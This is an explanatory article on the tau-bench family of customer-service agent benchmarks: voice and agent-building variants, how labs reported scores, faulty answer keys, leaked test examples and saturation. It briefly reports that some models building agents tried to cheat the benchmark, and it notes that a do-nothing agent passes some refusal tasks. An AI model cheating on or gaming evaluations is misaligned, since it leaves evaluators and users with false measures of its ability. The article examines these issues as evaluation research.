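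Tau-Voice turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls in which both sides can speak at once. The simulated caller can interrupt, cough or say "hold on" to someone else, and the researchers can add background noise, accents and a poor connection. Ray and colleagues tested voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The systems completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. When the tasks were run in text, GPT-5 completed 85%, and GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, completed 54%.

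Many calls failed at the first step because the agent misheard a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out, and so could not confirm the caller's identity. But logic errors were at least as common as transcription errors in the failures the researchers reviewed. Accents alone lowered xAI's retail score by 18 points and Google's by one. The voices were synthetic, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the systems would perform with real speakers. In May 2026, Barres wrote on his website that voice systems had closed most of the gap to non-reasoning text models in about eight months.

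Ray and colleagues report single-trial success, which does not measure how consistent voice agents are. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a later voice benchmark, applies pass^k to spoken conversations in six simulated worlds.

### Hyper-tau-bench: building the agent

In September 2026, Sierra released a benchmark that tests whether a model can build a customer-service agent. The announcement, *Hyper-τ-bench*, describes acting as a reliable agent as "table stakes now", meaning the minimum that anyone expects. The banking scores and the gaps in pass^k show that models do not yet meet that standard everywhere, though customers may expect it.

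*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the records of a simulated business, such as handbooks, spreadsheets, emails and recorded calls. In some tasks, the model can also question a simulated client who knows requirements missing from the records. It has up to eight hours to write a working agent, which must stay within a budget for each conversation. The researchers then test the agent on customers the model has never seen. They also replaced the policy details in the retail and airline domains, because a model might remember the public versions from its training.

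The best system tested, Claude Opus 5 working in Anthropic's Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of the tests. The pass rate was 72.8% in retail, 55.9% in airline, 48.2% in telecom and 5.9% in banking. Banking dominates the overall score because it accounts for 35 of the 53 building tasks. If all four domains counted equally, the average would be about 46%.

Sierra contrasts the 23.9% with the 82.2% that the same class of model reaches when paired with an engineer. This comparison favors the engineer, who, according to the paper, was one of the benchmark's authors and worked from the correct requirements, which the models had to discover. The 82.2% shows that much better agents are possible within the same limits, but not how much an ordinary engineer would improve the score.

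The models overlooked information that was available to them. In the largest banking tasks, they opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest. When the client alone knew 20 to 25 of the requirements, the models asked at most four questions. Agents they built without asking any questions scored 16% on average, while those built after four or more questions scored 50%. Some models also tried to cheat, without success.

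A better design could also help. In one telecom experiment, a single line of advice on structuring the agent raised the score from 31% to 67%. Each system built only one agent per task, so the researchers could not measure how much quality varies between attempts.

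## How Anthropic and OpenAI have used the scores, and the errors found in the tasks

Anthropic and OpenAI have quoted tau-bench results when announcing new models. Their headline figures are single-trial success rates (pass^1), and the test conditions have varied between announcements. The table compares four announcements from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Simulated customer | Set-up of the agent |
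|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | tau-bench | 46.0% | 69.2% | – | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | tau-bench, with some corrections | 58.4% | 81.2% | – | Not stated | Planning tool, extra airline instructions, up to 100 steps |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | tau-bench | 49.4% | 68.0% | – | GPT-4o | No custom tools or prompts; step limit not stated |
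| GPT-5 (August 2025) | tau2-bench | 62.6% | 81.1% | 96.7% | Not stated | High reasoning effort; step limit not stated |

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) used tau-bench as evidence that the upgraded Sonnet was better at using tools. On retail tasks, the upgrade scored 69.2%, compared with 62.6% for the original Sonnet, and on airline tasks it scored 46.0%, compared with 36.0%. The announcement did not mention pass^k, but Anthropic's more technical *Model Card Addendum* for the same models explained the metric and reported that the upgraded Sonnet led for every k from 1 to 8 in both domains. The addendum showed the pass^k curve only for retail.

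The airline figures are on the leaderboard that Yao and colleagues kept with the benchmark's code:

| Model | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^4 | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 46.0% | 22.5% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 20.0% | 60.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | 36.0% | 13.9% | 62.6% | 38.7% |

The announcement left out pass^4, so it did not show that the airline score halves when the agent has to succeed four times in a row. The omission did not exaggerate the improvement, since the upgrade raised the airline pass^4 score by 62% in relative terms, compared with 28% for pass^1. The lead over GPT-4o was small on either measure, at one or two tasks out of 50.

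Anthropic's test was probably close to the original. Anthropic measured an older model, Claude 3 Opus, at 34.5% on airline tasks and 45.1% on retail tasks, both within one percentage point of the figures in the tau-bench paper.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the "think" tool

Four months later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announced another record on tau-bench. The scores were 81.2% in retail and 58.4% in airline, according to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race*. The airline score was 12 points above Anthropic's published score for its previous model, but the agent had extra help this time.

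Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red* reprints Anthropic's appendix explaining the changes. Anthropic added instructions to the airline policy that told Claude to make better use of a "planning" tool, where it could write down its thoughts during the conversation. It also raised the step limit from 30 to 100, which probably mattered little because most trials took fewer than 30 steps and only one took more than 50. Anthropic retested Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the tasks had been slightly improved since October.

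In March 2025, Anthropic published a post on what it now called the "think" tool, with results that help separate the model's contribution from that of the set-up. According to the definition quoted in Willison (2025), *The "think" tool*, the tool obtains no new information and changes no data, but only adds a thought to a log. The model can use it to reason after seeing the result of a tool call, whereas extended thinking, a separate feature of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, happens before the model starts its response.

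These are the airline results:

| Set-up | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tool and airline instructions | 58.4% | 38.4% | 34.0% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| Think tool alone | 40.4% | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| None of these | 33.2% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

(The text of the post gives slightly different single-trial figures for the first and last rows, 57.0% and 37.0%.)

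With no extra help, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 33.2%, below the 46.0% that Anthropic had published for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because the tasks had changed a little, but it suggests that the better set-up accounts for much of the apparent progress on the airline tasks. The tool added seven of the 25 points between the bottom and top rows, and the instructions added the other 18.

The instructions gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Any company could write something similar for its own agent, so 58.4% is a reasonable estimate of how well Claude could do after careful preparation. But it is a poor basis for ranking Claude against a model that had only the standard prompt.

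Anthropic also reported that the gains from the think tool lasted up to k = 5. In the airline domain, this was true only when the tool was combined with the instructions, and that combination more than tripled pass^5. The tool alone raised pass^1 by seven points but did not change pass^5. In retail, where the rules are simpler, the tool alone raised pass^1 from 78.3% to 81.2%. Yao and colleagues had found in 2024 that a think tool did not help their function-calling agents, so newer models may be better at using one. In a note later added to the post, Anthropic recommends extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature has improved.

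In an undated post, Sierra wrote that pass^k had shown Anthropic's team how strong models degrade over repeated attempts, and that this prompted the team to adopt self-reflection and extended thinking. Anthropic's documents show only that it adopted pass^k to report consistency and used it to compare set-ups. In its launch post for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave a different reason for extended thinking, saying that every leading model should have reasoning built in and that this helps with mathematics, physics and coding. The post does not mention pass^k.

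### GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the choice of domain

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* described its test conditions more fully than Anthropic's first announcement had. The scores were averages over five runs, without custom tools or prompts. When OpenAI used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o to simulate the customer, GPT-4.1's score as the retail agent rose from 68.0% to 73.6%, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 55.8% to 65.4%.

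OpenAI argued that the higher scores were the true ones, because GPT-4.1 follows instructions better and so makes a better simulated customer. It makes sense to remove failures caused by a confused customer, but Zhou and colleagues later found that simulated customers tend to be easier to serve than real people, so a higher score is not necessarily more realistic. Changing the simulated customer raised GPT-4.1's own retail score by 5.6 points, almost as much as the 6.6-point gain Anthropic had announced between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

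Five runs are enough to calculate pass^k for any k up to 5, but OpenAI published only the averages.

By August 2025, OpenAI had moved to tau2-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave prominence to a score of 96.7% in telecom, where no model had scored above 49% when Sierra released the domain two months earlier. The other two domains appeared only in a table near the end. In airline, GPT-5 scored 62.6%, slightly below the 64.8% of OpenAI's older model o3. In retail it scored 81.1%, compared with 80.2% for o3. (Ray and colleagues later measured GPT-5 at 90% in telecom.)

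A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, accused OpenAI of cherry-picking. Ted Sanders, who had written that part of the post, replied that OpenAI does highlight results that make it look good, but that telecom is the better test. He argued that a good solution in retail or airline can score zero because it differs from the one in the answer key. He thought this was part of why scores had stalled at around 80% in retail and 60% in airline, and that "even a literal superintelligence would probably plateau here". Telecom avoids the problem because its grading checks only the final outcome.

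Later audits showed that Sanders was right about the unreliable answer keys, but he was probably too pessimistic about the plateau. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later scored 70.0% on the original airline tasks (LLM Stats, *TAU-bench Airline*) and 86.2% on the retail ones (LLM Stats, *TAU-bench Retail*). Relying on telecom also has a drawback, because airline gives better evidence of whether an agent follows arbitrary written rules. A company that needs an agent to refuse forbidden refunds should care more about GPT-5's 62.6% on airline than its 96.7% on telecom, even allowing for some bad answer keys.

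Bret Taylor, Sierra's co-founder and chief executive, became chair of OpenAI's board in November 2023 and held that position when OpenAI published both sets of results. His role is not evidence that he influenced OpenAI's choice of benchmark, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic was already using tau-bench in October 2024.

### Faulty tasks

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton therefore uses only the other 26 in its main results.

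Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* pages give the model a success rate of 51.6% on the full set and 67.7% on the clean subset. If both figures come from the same five runs of each task, the model passed only 34% of trials on the faulty tasks. The pages also imply that all five runs had the same outcome on 14 of the 26 sound tasks, but on only eight of the 24 faulty ones. The faults probably made GPT-5.2 look less capable and less consistent, although the faulty tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

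An agent can pass a faulty task. If a request is ambiguous, the simulated customer may happen to choose the option in the answer key. If the key is wrong, an agent that makes the same mistake passes. So correcting a task can lower a model's score as well as raise it.

The grading method also has a weakness that correcting the answer keys can't fix. In some tasks the right response is to refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. If such a task also doesn't require the agent to state any particular information, an agent that does nothing passes. It would pass every time, so it would get a perfect pass^k score for consistency on that task.

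### Leaked examples and differing results

Princeton also found that one of its own scaffolds showed the agent worked examples before it started, and that some of them came from the test. Princeton removed all results obtained with that scaffold in December 2025, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard. An earlier copy of Princeton's *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)* page shows that GPT-4.1 had scored 56% with the scaffold. The leaderboard still lists two other results for the model, 36% and 16%.

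Including OpenAI's 49.4%, one model has four different scores on the same 50 tasks. Chance explains some of the spread, because Princeton's remaining results each come from a single run, and a single run of 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven percentage points. But the difference between 16% and 49.4% is far too large for chance to explain, and must come mainly from how each group set up the agent.

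Retail results vary too, though less, because there are more tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.2% in the single run on Princeton's *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard, nine points below Anthropic's headline figure and six below its result without the think tool.

Rankings that combine scores from different sources hide these differences. Steel.dev, a company that publishes a tau-bench leaderboard, lists GPT-5.2 at 69.9% from Sierra's own tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 68.4% from Alibaba's blog, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 67.8% from a Google DeepMind report. Changing only the simulated customer moved GPT-4.1's retail score by more than the 2.1 points between the highest and lowest of these scores. On LLM Stats' retail leaderboard, all 25 scores are self-reported.

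When Sierra launched a new leaderboard, it too complained, in *𝜏-Bench leaderboard*, that developers rarely share the prompts, settings and computing budgets behind their scores. Entries on the new leaderboard link to this information, and Sierra marks a result as verified if the developer also submits the full conversations, which others can inspect.

### Sierra's corrections

Sierra made its first round of fixes in tau2-bench and, in a notice on the original code, asked people to use the newer version. It made the largest round with tau3-bench in March 2026. Its code repository lists more than 75 task fixes. If each fix was to a different task, Sierra changed more than a quarter of the 278 tasks in the airline, retail and telecom domains.

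Many of the fixes came from outside Sierra. The company gives most credit to Amazon, whose researchers had audited the tasks and produced a corrected set called tau2-bench Verified. Others came from users who proposed changes to the public code, including several from Anthropic. The fixes correct wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and bring the grading closer to the written policies.

Anthropic has helped correct a test that it uses to promote its models. A lab that studies its models' failures is well placed to notice errors in the answer key, and anyone can inspect a change to public code. The corrections could still be biased, because labs have more reason to investigate tasks that their models fail than tasks that they pass, and so are more likely to find faults that lower their scores than faults that raise them. Yao and colleagues ran a similar risk when they used GPT-4 Turbo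 to check the original tasks.

The corrections also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. If a model scores higher on tau3-bench than an older model did on tau2-bench, the difference may come from better answer keys. A fair comparison requires testing both models on the same version of the tasks. Anthropic did this in February 2025, when it retested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an updated version.

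### What a score near 100% means

Telecom scores have almost no room left to improve. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The gap is about half a task per run of the 114 tasks, which is too small to show which model is better. The *tau2-bench* entry in AIMS, a database of AI test results at Stanford, marks the whole benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

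A score this high is evidence of consistency, even when a lab reports only pass^1. If an agent fails 0.7% of trials on average, the chance of at least one failure in four trials of a task, averaged over the tasks, is at most 4 × 0.7%, or 2.8%. Its pass^4 is therefore at least 97.2%, however the failures are spread. For GPT-5's 96.7%, the same calculation guarantees only 86.8%. On these telecom tasks, the best models succeed in all four trials almost as often as they succeed in one.

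They have also exceeded the limit of about 94% that the simulated customer's errors seemed to impose in 2025. Either the true error rate was lower than estimated from the small sample of reviewed conversations, or later tests used a more reliable simulated customer.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond those tasks. The telecom tasks all combine faults from the same 15 groups, and the program that generates them is public, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar problems. Scores in the banking domain are far lower. The best model succeeded on about 25% of the banking tasks when Sierra released them in March 2026, and the top score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard had risen to 51.3% by December.
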